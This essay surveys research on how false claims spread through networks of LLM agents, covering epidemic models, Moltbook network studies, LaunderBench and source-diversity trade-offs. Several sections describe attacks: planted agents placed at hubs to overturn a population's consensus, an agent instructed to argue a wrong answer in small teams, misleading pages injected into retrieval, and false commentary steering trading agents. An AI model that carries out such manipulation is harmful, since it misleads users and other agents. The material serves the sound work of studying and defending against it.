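In the reach model, websites supply pages, agents write answers, and a wrong answer misleads only the person who reads it. But agents can also read each other's output, through posts on shared sites, messages within teams, and web pages that search indexes pick up. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while working on a benchmark. When agents read each other's output, one wrong answer can cause others, even from agents that never used the corrupted source.

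### When an error spreads and when it dies out

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a standard model of epidemics, describes this kind of spread. Every node is either healthy or infected. An infected node infects each healthy neighbor at a rate ν and recovers at a rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. The infection dies out if the spreading rate λ = ν/δ is below the *epidemic threshold* λ_c, and persists if it is above. For agents, infection would mean repeating a false claim, and recovery would mean correcting or forgetting it.

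Hubs lower the threshold because they are more likely to catch the infection and also pass it to more neighbors. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, worked this out with an approximation that treats all nodes with the same degree alike. Let Θ be the chance that a link leads to an infected node. While infections are rare, a node with k links is infected with a probability of about λkΘ. A random link leads to a node of degree k with probability k·p_k/⟨k⟩, so

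Θ = sum over k of (k·p_k/⟨k⟩)·λkΘ = λΘ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

The infection only just sustains itself when λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = 1, which gives

λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ = 1/κ.

This is the same κ that determines whether a network has a giant component. The Poisson network from the earlier example has κ = 5 and a threshold of 0.20, while the network with degrees 2 and 22 has κ = 13 and a threshold of 0.08. The hubs that helped the second network survive the most accidents also let weaker infections persist, because they provide so many routes between nodes. In an infinitely large scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the threshold is zero.

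That is less serious than it sounds, partly because real networks are finite and so have a threshold above zero. The review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing this out. An infection can also persist without becoming common. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)) for small λ, which is about 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. They thought this could explain why computer viruses of the 1990s survived for months at very low levels, although antivirus software was usually available within weeks.

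The epidemic threshold also depends on whether nodes can be reinfected. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) showed that when they can, as in the SIS model, the threshold falls to zero in any large random network whose biggest hub keeps growing, even if the network isn't scale-free. If recovered nodes become immune, the approximate threshold stays above zero in networks whose connections per node follow a power law with an exponent above 3. An agent that starts every conversation afresh is closer to the SIS case, because it forgets a false claim when the conversation ends but can pick it up again in its next search.

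### A social network of agents

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* collected 1.54 million comments from it and drew a link from each commenter to the account that wrote the post. An account's in-degree is the number of accounts that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of accounts whose posts it commented on. The study then removed some of the 39,924 accounts and measured how much of the giant component, the largest connected group of accounts, was left.

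| Accounts removed | At random | Highest in-degree first | Highest out-degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing about 400 of the busiest commenters cut off nearly a quarter of all accounts. One account had written 120,969 comments. At least a quarter of the accounts had never written a comment, so their only links came from accounts that had commented on their posts. Much of the fragility therefore probably comes from accounts with very few links, as Magnien and colleagues found in simulated networks.

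This is the classic contrast between accidents and attacks, but it is weak evidence of how falsehoods would spread. The test used two-way links, whereas a claim in a post travels from the author to the readers. The busiest commenters, whose removal did the most damage, may not be the most-read accounts. An account can also comment on a post without believing it.

Agents on Moltbook seem to influence each other very little. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day, so an attacker who took over one might soon lose its audience. However, the comparison measured the general meaning of posts, so it would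 miss an agent that accepted one false date but kept writing about its usual subjects.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, found signs of short phrases spreading among 90,704 Moltbook agents. A few phrases spread very widely, and agents were more likely to use a phrase the more often they had been exposed to it, although each further exposure added less. But the study counted phrases as short as two words, which agents can easily come up with independently. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions an ongoing debate over how many Moltbook accounts are really run by humans.

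### Planting agents in networks of different shapes

Passaro and colleagues tested influence directly, in simulations of up to 100,000 agents. In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent's choice depends on its last five encounters. To keep the cost down, the simulations used choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, instead of querying the models live.

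For the attack, the team started with 10,000 agents that agreed on one word and replaced some of them with agents that always chose the other word. They then looked for the *critical mass*, the smallest share of planted agents that converted the whole population in at least half of the runs. The table gives medians over all models and word pairs.

| Where the planted agents sit | Network with large hubs | Network with nearly equal degrees |
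|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Large hubs made the population slightly harder to convert from random positions and much easier to convert from the best ones. This matches the pattern in the classic experiment on accidents and attacks, except that here the hubs stay in place and pass on something different. There is also a tipping point, which the reach model lacked.

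The hubs' advantage comes from how often they interact. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have an average of 55 links each, against 8.6 for the whole population, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents hold the same share, and the least-connected 35% hold roughly that share too. In the other network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions. In both networks, the attacker therefore needs about the same share of the conversations wherever the planted agents sit. As with the removal of hubs, the advantage depends on how hard each hub is to take over.

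The models differed widely. With Llama, between 1 and 32 planted agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn agreement on the less favored word in six pairs, and in some cases the agreement collapsed without any attack. The game also has no right answer, so an agent loses nothing by giving in to the majority. An agent asked for the date of a treaty can look it up, and should be harder to sway if it finds an accurate source.

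### One attacker in a small team

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four to eight agents on multiple-choice questions that had right answers, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing software tools. The agents discussed the questions for ten rounds, and one agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The paper measured the attack's success as the share of the other agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions the team got right without an attacker.

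In teams of six, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time when it was at the center of a star network, where every other agent could talk only to it. It succeeded 33% of the time when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. These are averages over six language models. Success also varied widely by model, from an average of 9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 49% for the much smaller Ministral-3-14B in one set of tests without defenses.

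Six agents are very few, but the team also used a mathematical model of opinions that fitted most of the discussions closely. In this model, an honest agent's final belief is

(1 − ψ) × its initial belief + ψ × the weighted average of its neighbors' final beliefs,

where ψ measures how far it gives way to others. The attacker never changes its mind. At the center of a star with N agents, it is the only neighbor of the other N − 1, so its share of the group's average final opinion is

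(1 + (N − 1)ψ) / N.

The formulas for the other positions are longer. If ψ = 0.5 and agents pay equal attention to all their neighbors, they give these shares:

| Attacker's position | 6 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Center of a star | 58% | 51% |
| Full network | 31% | 2% |
| Edge of a star | 23% | 1% |

As the group grows, the attacker's share shrinks toward zero unless the attacker is at the center. The experiments are consistent with this, since adding agents reduced the attacker's success least at the center, but they included at most eight agents. The prediction also assumes equal attention. An attacker who always gets a fixed share of everyone's attention keeps some influence in any position, however large the group.

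A star network is also an extreme case, because the outer agents receive messages only from the hub. An agent that reads ten web pages is less exposed, unless all the pages repeat the same claim.

### The slower loop through the web

Agents that never exchange messages can still influence each other through published pages. Someone asks an agent a question, publishes the wrong answer as an article, and another agent retrieves the article months later. Whether this loop amplifies errors depends on a branching factor,

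R = q × m × p,

where q is the average number of pages published per wrong answer, m is the number of later answers that retrieve each page, and p is the chance that such an answer repeats the error. If R is below 1, each wrong answer leads to 1/(1 − R) wrong answers in total, including itself. If R is above 1, the error keeps spreading until someone corrects it or it runs out of new answers to reach.

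Nobody has measured R, but researchers have measured parts of the loop. About one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained AI-generated text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Agents cite such pages, perhaps more often than the 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) put the figure for ChatGPT at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

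The gap between these results probably has more to do with the tests than with the web. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, asked mostly for product comparisons and similar topics, which marketers favor. They also used a different detector and counted pages that it labeled as a mixture of human and AI writing. These figures don't show how often an agent's mistake ends up on a page, because an AI-written page may be accurate and its facts may come from a human.

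*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a simulation that started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 AI-written pages to each set. When the added pages were competent summaries of the originals, they made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy hardly changed, partly because the summaries contained the right answer more often than the original pages did.

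When the added pages were deliberately misleading, they did much worse. They took up 19% of the top ten results under a standard keyword-based ranking method and less than 0.1% under a ranker built on a language model, and the answers almost never cited them. So in this test, the loop favored AI-written pages in general but filtered out most of the false ones. However, the misleading pages were mass-produced with a small model, and a careful attacker could probably do better.

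Druck and Smith had a model answer a question from real web pages, expand its answer into an article, and then answer the question again with that article among its sources. After many rounds, the model gave essentially the same answer every time in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. A single article could start this. In one version, the share of questions comparing products, people or places that had uniform answers rose from 3% to 23% after the first article replaced a real source. Models also cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would suggest.

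Which answer survived depended partly on chance. *Half-Life* appeared in all of the first ten answers about the best video games ever made, and in none of the last ten. Druck and Smith measured lost variety, not falsehood, but an error could presumably become entrenched in the same way. Their simulations leave out the new pages that people would normally keep writing, and the same model wrote and read all the articles. The effect could be much slower and weaker on the live web.

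### Hubs that agents both read and write to

Hubs lower the epidemic threshold so sharply because a hub in that model has many links for catching the infection and equally many for passing it on. A website can have many links of only one kind, like a news agency that agents cite constantly but that publishes none of their output. If someone corrupts the agency's content, many answers go wrong, but those answers don't return to the agency and spread further.

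Agents may both read a popular platform where anyone can post and add pages to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wrong answer in 100 ends up on a web page, that a page on the platform is retrieved for 1,000 later answers and a page elsewhere for 10, and that 30% of those answers repeat the error. If 5% of the new pages go to the platform, the average page reaches about 60 answers. Each wrong answer then leads directly to an average of 0.18 more (R = 0.18), so 100 wrong answers lead to only about 22 more in total. If half of the new pages go to the platform, R is 1.5 and the error spreads. R passes 1, the threshold for spreading, when the platform receives about a third of the pages.

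The loop could plausibly start on the sites that agents cite most, since Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on most of them. But R depends on how much of the agents' output people post there and how long it stays up, and neither is known. Moderators lower m by removing false posts quickly, and agents lower p by checking claims elsewhere. Either effect could keep R below 1, even on a very popular platform.

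Teams where one central agent reads every message and writes to all the others most closely resemble hub-dominated networks. Abedini and colleagues note that such star-shaped teams are common. An attacker who controls the central agent doesn't have to compete with other sources for the members' attention, and adding members gives little protection. If the members can also search the web or talk to each other directly, the attacker loses part of that advantage.

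## Why agreement among agents may not be independent confirmation

Someone who doubts an agent's answer can put the same question to a few other agents. Their agreement is good evidence for the answer if the agents tend to make their mistakes on different questions. Under premise 5, however, errors from shared sources coincide, so the other agents repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

### What makes a majority reliable

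The classic argument for trusting a crowd is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if p is above 1/2, the majority's accuracy rises with n and approaches 100%. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 92% with eleven, and more than 99.99% with 101. If p is below 1/2, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

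Dietrich and List (2004) dropped the assumption that jurors have independent access to the truth, as Bara recounts in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). In their model, all jurors see the same body of evidence, and each votes according to what it seems to show. More jurors can correct each other's misreadings but not the evidence itself, so even perfectly competent jurors go wrong when the evidence is misleading.

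Suppose the evidence points to the right answer in 90% of cases, and each agent interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One agent is right in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If 101 agents were independent and each had that accuracy, their majority would almost never be wrong. If they all share the same evidence, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding agents doesn't help. The size of the majority doesn't reveal these errors either, because it is about 80% whether the evidence is good or misleading.

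Agents that search the web usually see different parts of what is available, which is closer to the model in *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), where each agent draws a few items at random from a common pool of evidence and goes with the majority of them. If the pool has 100 pages, 60 of them accurate, and each agent reads five, a single agent is right 69% of the time and a majority of 101 agents is right more than 99.9% of the time. If an attacker leaves only 45 of the pages accurate, a single agent's accuracy falls to 40%, but the majority's falls to about 3%. Comparing many agents' answers therefore becomes unreliable at the same point as majority voting within a single agent, when fewer than half the pages are accurate.

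Agents that exchange estimates face a related problem. Golub and Jackson (2010) studied groups whose members start with independent guesses and then repeatedly average their own with their neighbors'. The group settles on a weighted average of the original guesses, in which member i has a weight, or influence, of s_i, and the weights add up to 1. If each guess has an error variance of v, the variance of the final estimate is

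v × (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²).

The variance of the group's estimate shrinks toward zero as the group grows only if the largest influence does too. If one member keeps an influence of 1/4 in a group of any size, the variance never falls below v/16, where v is the variance of a single member's estimate, so a million members do no better than 16 equally influential ones. Even without an attack, then, one member that everybody listens to can keep the group from finding the truth.

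### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Shared evidence makes errors correlated, and a simple formula gives the cost. Suppose n agents estimate a number, each with error variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (v/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)), compared with v/n for independent agents. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent agents. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2.

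| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many agents agree, their reports are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so even with a modest correlation, most reports in a large crowd add little. Bara traces the formula to survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. It is exact when errors are normally distributed and all equally correlated, but only approximate for yes-or-no reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated that three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.70 independent ones in their setting, while the formula gives 1.88.

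### Reports that add nothing

To discount for common origin, someone has to know about it. Bara asks whether that is possible from the reports alone. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already received, and Z a new report. The new report adds no information if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

which means that anyone who has already read R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many users. The definition ignores wording and authorship. A fresh article by a different writer adds nothing if everything in it comes from reports the reader has already seen.

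The proof that text alone can't reveal this takes only two reports. Suppose a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced beforehand, each report is right 70% of the time, and both answer "yes". If one is a copy of the other, the probability of "yes" is 70%. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any rule based only on the reports has to give the same probability both times. That probability is off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the cases. The reader needs outside information about where the reports came from.

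Bara tested how much harm this does by having a small language model read short memos about invented companies and work out each company's quarterly revenue from three figures in its memo. The memos' totals typically missed the true revenue by about 10%. Bara then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. When Bara treated every report as independent, the intervals contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases with one report per company, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the interval much narrower but did not make the estimate much more accurate.

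A control experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. The intervals contained the truth 40% of the time when all the reports drew on one memo and 92.7% of the time when each had its own, so having many reports did no harm by itself. In the first experiment, a method that accounted for which reports shared a memo did much better, with intervals that contained the truth 85% to 94% of the time.

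Grouping reports that look alike and counting each group once can mislead, because the number of groups can depend heavily on wording. Bara rewrote the explanations that accompanied the reports and left the estimates unchanged. The rewriting changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of memos changed it by only 0.04. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, and similar wording is often a useful clue on the real web, but an attacker can easily reword a page. The study used one model and one kind of document, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

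### Whether models notice a common origin

Web pages often name or link to their sources, so an agent may have clues to where an answer came from. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models use these clues. It gave twelve models 100 sets of five pages, each set about an invented fact. All five pages in a set gave the same answer, but their citations led back to a single weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing.

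Seven of the models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, with GPT-4o-mini the worst. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in at most 5% of cases. These five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that rested on independent records, so they weren't simply refusing to commit.

However, some of them had responded to the weak wording of the original page, not to the shared origin. To check this, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages traced back to either one origin or two.

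| Model | Called established, one origin | Called established, two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three models changed their answers decisively. The other six responded about as little as the last three in the table. An attacker whose original page sounds confident would therefore mislead most of the twelve.

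Models can also recognize a common origin and then fail to act on it. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weakly sourced claims. But when it wrote an answer from its own summary of the pages, it called 76 of them established. Attaching its earlier verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same failure in medicine, where models could tell that two reports came from one clinical trial but still counted them as independent support.

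Repetition can lead a model to accept a claim it would otherwise doubt. Metales and colleagues asked models to judge false reports about invented people as true, false or unsure. Gemini Pro answered "true" 11% of the time when given one report, 59% when given three copies, and 100% when given three differently worded reports. Chen and colleagues, however, found that three copies of one source persuaded Gemini 3 Flash no more often than a single copy did. The tasks differed, so it is hard to tell how general either result is. Apparent variety persuaded both Gemini models more than plain copying did. But Llama 3.2, which Metales and colleagues also tested, accepted identical copies more often than different wordings (71% against 34%).

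Some newer models can do the arithmetic for combining dependent reports almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues gave six models puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so each puzzle had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 and two open models, Qwen and Gemma, gave dependent reports too much weight. When a source's three reports were exact duplicates, they should have counted as one report, but Haiku counted them as about 2.9, Qwen as about 3.4 and Gemma as about 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to reports that were only partly dependent.

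Telling models to count each source once isn't a safe fix. The instruction improved Claude Haiku's answers when the reports were duplicates, but made them worse when each report contained new information. It also hurt the two best models, which followed it exactly and discarded evidence they had been weighing correctly. In the worst case, with independent reports, their answers were about 21 percentage points from the correct probability.

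These puzzles remove the hardest part of the real task by stating how strongly the sources' errors depend on one another, which no website does. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers, the two best models matched the exact answer in fewer than half of 998 puzzles. Some drop in accuracy was inevitable, because the exact answer depended on the missing numbers. LaunderBench also made the task easier than it is on the web, because every set of pages included the citations that led back to the origin.

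A person comparing several agents' answers is in a weaker position than the agents. The answers may cite ten websites that all repeat one press release, or omit the page that misled the agents. The person's situation is close to the one in Bara's proof, because they see matching reports but little about where those reports came from.

### Agents that err together without sharing a source

Agents can also make the same mistake because their models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their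 errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. The models answered without searching, so these errors can't have come from retrieved pages.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the outcomes of 568 questions from a forecasting website without looking anything up. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong. But Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

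Using models from different companies reduces the correlation, though this may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

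If two models each accept a false claim 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept it 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations in pairs of open models of 0.36 within a family, which would raise that 1% to 4.2%, and 0.26 across families, which would raise it to 3.3%. In their data, shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across families, and with another way of reading the models' judgments they rose slightly. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, and a model from another family may be wrong more often.

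### Telling the two causes apart

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a shared model from that of a shared environment in simulated financial markets. It splits the part of an agent's behavior that doesn't respond to mispricing into a component shared by agents on the same model family, one shared by all agents in the same environment, and individual noise. Switching to another model family removes only the model component.

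The same split works for errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the error variance comes from the source, 30% from the model and 40% from individual noise. Two agents that share both have a correlation of 0.6, and two that share only one have 0.3. A hundred agents are then worth this many independent ones:

| | All use the same source | Each uses a different source |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same model | 1.7 | 3.3 |
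| Each uses a different model | 3.3 | 100 |

If agents differ only in their models or only in their sources, a hundred of them provide about as much independent confirmation as three, because whichever they still share keeps their errors correlated. Real agents won't reach the ideal in the bottom right corner, since models from different companies also make similar errors.

In the market simulation, agents traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With mixed, harmless commentary, agents running on any of three models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the random traders did. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone.

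Only the content of the shared commentary changed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence that a shared false source can push agents into the same error. It is weaker evidence about mixed populations, because all the agents in each simulation ran on the same model. Agents on different models might have offset each other's errors, though that seems unlikely because all three models did badly when tested separately. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, and agents in ordinary use would have other sources to check.

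Bara's experiment separates the causes more cleanly because it used the same model throughout and varied the number of memos. The model's errors across repeated readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.72, so asking it again corrected few of them. By Bara's rough estimates, 40% of the error shared by all reports on a memo came from the memo and 60% from the model's habits. These proportions depend on how inaccurate Bara chose to make the memos, and a page that an attacker has falsified could be much further from the truth.

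The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found, in over ten million trials with twelve models, that models more readily adopt an error from an outside source when they were already inclined to make it. A false page that repeats a common misconception could therefore mislead agents across more models than an equally prominent page with an unfamiliar error.

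None of these studies isolates the effect of shared sources in deployed agents. Kim and colleagues and Spiro used no retrieval, and Bara and Ross and colleagues used invented material. The Cornell simulation of altered Reddit comments gave three research agents the same false text, but all three ran on GPT-4o-mini. A proper test would put the same questions to agents from several companies and record every page they retrieved. It would then check whether two agents made the same error more often when they had read the same page, both for pairs running the same model and for pairs running different ones.

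Until someone does this, the best indication is how much the agents' reading overlaps. At most 4% of the pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected were cited by more than one of four services, although the pages the services read but didn't cite may overlap more. One false page on a widely covered subject therefore probably won't mislead all the services unless other sites copy it. If only one or two pages cover a subject, agents from every company are likely to find the same ones, so asking another agent adds little.

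## When adding weaker sources is worth the loss of accuracy

Agents often use the same sources because those sources are good. In the Cornell simulation, official health websites probably kept the planted comments out of answers about muscle-building supplements. An agent that replaces some of these sites with weaker sources may give worse answers when nobody is attacking. Whether the extra safety is worth it depends on how much accuracy the agent loses and how likely an attack is.

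### One good source against three weaker ones

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the best source gives the right one 95% of the time. An agent could instead consult three weaker sources, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, and go with the majority. By the reasoning behind the jury theorem, the majority is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%.

This is only 1.1 percentage points worse than the best source.

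Now suppose an attacker falsifies one of each agent's sources. The agent with a single source is always wrong, but the agent with three is right whenever its other two sources are, which happens 0.85² = 72% of the time.

If attacks affect a share q of questions, the two agents are equally accurate when

0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.939 × (1 − q) + 0.72 × q.

The break-even share of attacked questions is q = c / (c + g), where c is the accuracy the agent gives up when there is no attack (0.011) and g is the accuracy it keeps during one (0.72). The majority is therefore better if attacks affect more than about 1.5% of questions.

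The break-even point depends on how attackers choose their targets. It falls to 1.1% if they corrupt only the popular source. It rises to 4.6% if each source has the same independent chance of corruption, because using three sources gives attackers three chances to corrupt one.

Whether weaker sources are worth adding also depends on how harmful the errors are. An honest source might give a slightly outdated drug dose, while an attacker can choose the most harmful dose. If a wrong answer during an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary wrong answer, the majority is already better when attacks affect 0.15% of questions.

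### Changing the example

The table compares other sets of sources with the single source that is right 95% of the time. "Partly copied" means that on 30% of questions, all three sources repeat one original document.

| What the agent consults | Right, no attack | Right, under attack | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources, one corrupted | 93.9% | 72% | 1.5% |
| The same, but half of all attacks corrupt two sources | 93.9% | 36% | 2.9% |
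| Three partly copied sources, one copy corrupted | 91.2% | 76% | 4.7% |
| Three partly copied sources, original corrupted where there is one | 91.2% | 51% | 6.9% |
| Two sources at 85% and one at 60%, a better one corrupted | 87.6% | 51% | 12.7% |

The weak third source is the strongest reason not to spread reliance across several sources. If attackers always corrupted two of the three, following the majority would have no advantage.

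So far the agent has given up the best source. If it keeps that source and adds two independent ones that are right 85% of the time, the majority is right 96.5% of the time, which is better than the best source alone even without an attack. The two additions change the answer only when they both disagree with the best source. If the best source has accuracy a and the other two have accuracy b, adding them helps when

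(1 − a) × b² > a × (1 − b)².

If a is 95%, b has to be above about 81% for the two added sources to raise accuracy. Adding two sources at 80% lowers it to 94.4%. If two added sources at 85% copy each other, they outvote the best source whenever they disagree with it, so accuracy drops to 85%.

*Less is More*, by Dong, Saha and Srivastava, also argues that low-quality data can make the result worse when databases are combined. An agent could avoid some of this harm by giving better sources more weight, but it would have to know which sources are better and which copy from others.

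### One good program against three ordinary ones

Software engineers face a similar choice when they want to make a critical program more reliable. They can put all their effort into one version, or have three teams write separate versions and use the majority output. Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would be more reliable than one excellent version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this claim against two earlier experiments.

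In the first, 27 versions of a program each went through a million tests. A single version failed 0.070% of the tests on average, and a vote among three failed 0.0037%, or 19 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about 480 times less often than a single version. A single version from the better 15 failed 0.0031% of the tests on average, so avoiding the worst programs reduced failures slightly more than voting among three from the whole set.

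In the second experiment, 20 versions ran under six simulated conditions, some with broken sensors. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, and it helped least in the condition where the individual versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can assume diversity is the better investment without measuring how strongly the failures depend on each other.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Lui Sha's finding that, when development time is limited, one reliable implementation is almost always better than three that vote, even if their faults are uncorrelated. The equivalent for web sources would be to pay for more editors at the most used sites. However, these comparisons concern accidental faults. An attacker would look for the one version that everybody runs, so relying on it is riskier than the test results suggest.

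### Diversity within an agent and between agents

Diversity can mean that each agent consults several sources, or that different agents consult different sources. Research on banks shows that more of one can mean less of the other.

A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of assets is less likely to fail than one that holds a single kind. But if every bank holds the same broad mix, a loss large enough to make one fail will make them all fail. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, showed that banks are less likely to fail together if their holdings differ more, although the holdings that are safest for the system may not be safest for each bank.

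*Systemic risk from investment similarities* gives an example in which diversifying one fund makes a pair of funds less safe. The two funds each hold three assets, one of them in common. If the first fund sells everything, prices fall and the funds lose 67% of their combined value. If the second fund had spread its money over four assets, two of them shared with the first, the loss would be 72%.

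Suppose agents can draw on ten sources, each right 85% of the time with independent errors. In one arrangement, every agent consults all ten and goes with the majority, flipping a coin to break ties. In the other, ten equally popular agents each rely on a different source. The table shows the average share of right answers.

| Corrupted sources | All agents consult the same ten | Each agent relies on a different one |
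|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 85% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 82% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 42.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 34% |

Agents do much better consulting the same ten sources than separate ones until the attacker controls about half of the ten. After that, nearly all the agents are wrong, and a user who compares their answers sees only agreement. With separate sources, some agents would still be right, and the disagreement would show that something was wrong.

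Without an attack, a user who compared all ten single-source agents would also be right 99.4% of the time, but most people presumably ask only one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about hiring. In their simulations, employers who combined their separate estimates of 1,000 candidates into one ranking chose slightly better people than employers who each used their own estimate. Employers who all relied on the same single estimate did worst. The simulations had no attacker, so they correspond to the top row of the table.

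Pooling sources can't supply information that none of them contains. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied the chance that k models all get the same case wrong. If each model learns from its own independent data and is wrong with probability q, that chance is q^k, so three models that each fail 5% of the time all fail together once in 8,000 cases. If the models learn from one shared data set that contains no examples of some rare group, they may all fail on that group, however often they are retrained. In the worst case, cutting the chance of joint failure to γ takes about log(1/γ) times as much data. Ten agents that reread the same ten pages have the same problem if those pages leave something out.

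A third arrangement would give each agent three sources of its own. Each agent would then be right 93.9% of the time, and one corrupted source could affect only one agent. But ten agents would need 30 independent sources that are each right 85% of the time, and many questions don't have that many.

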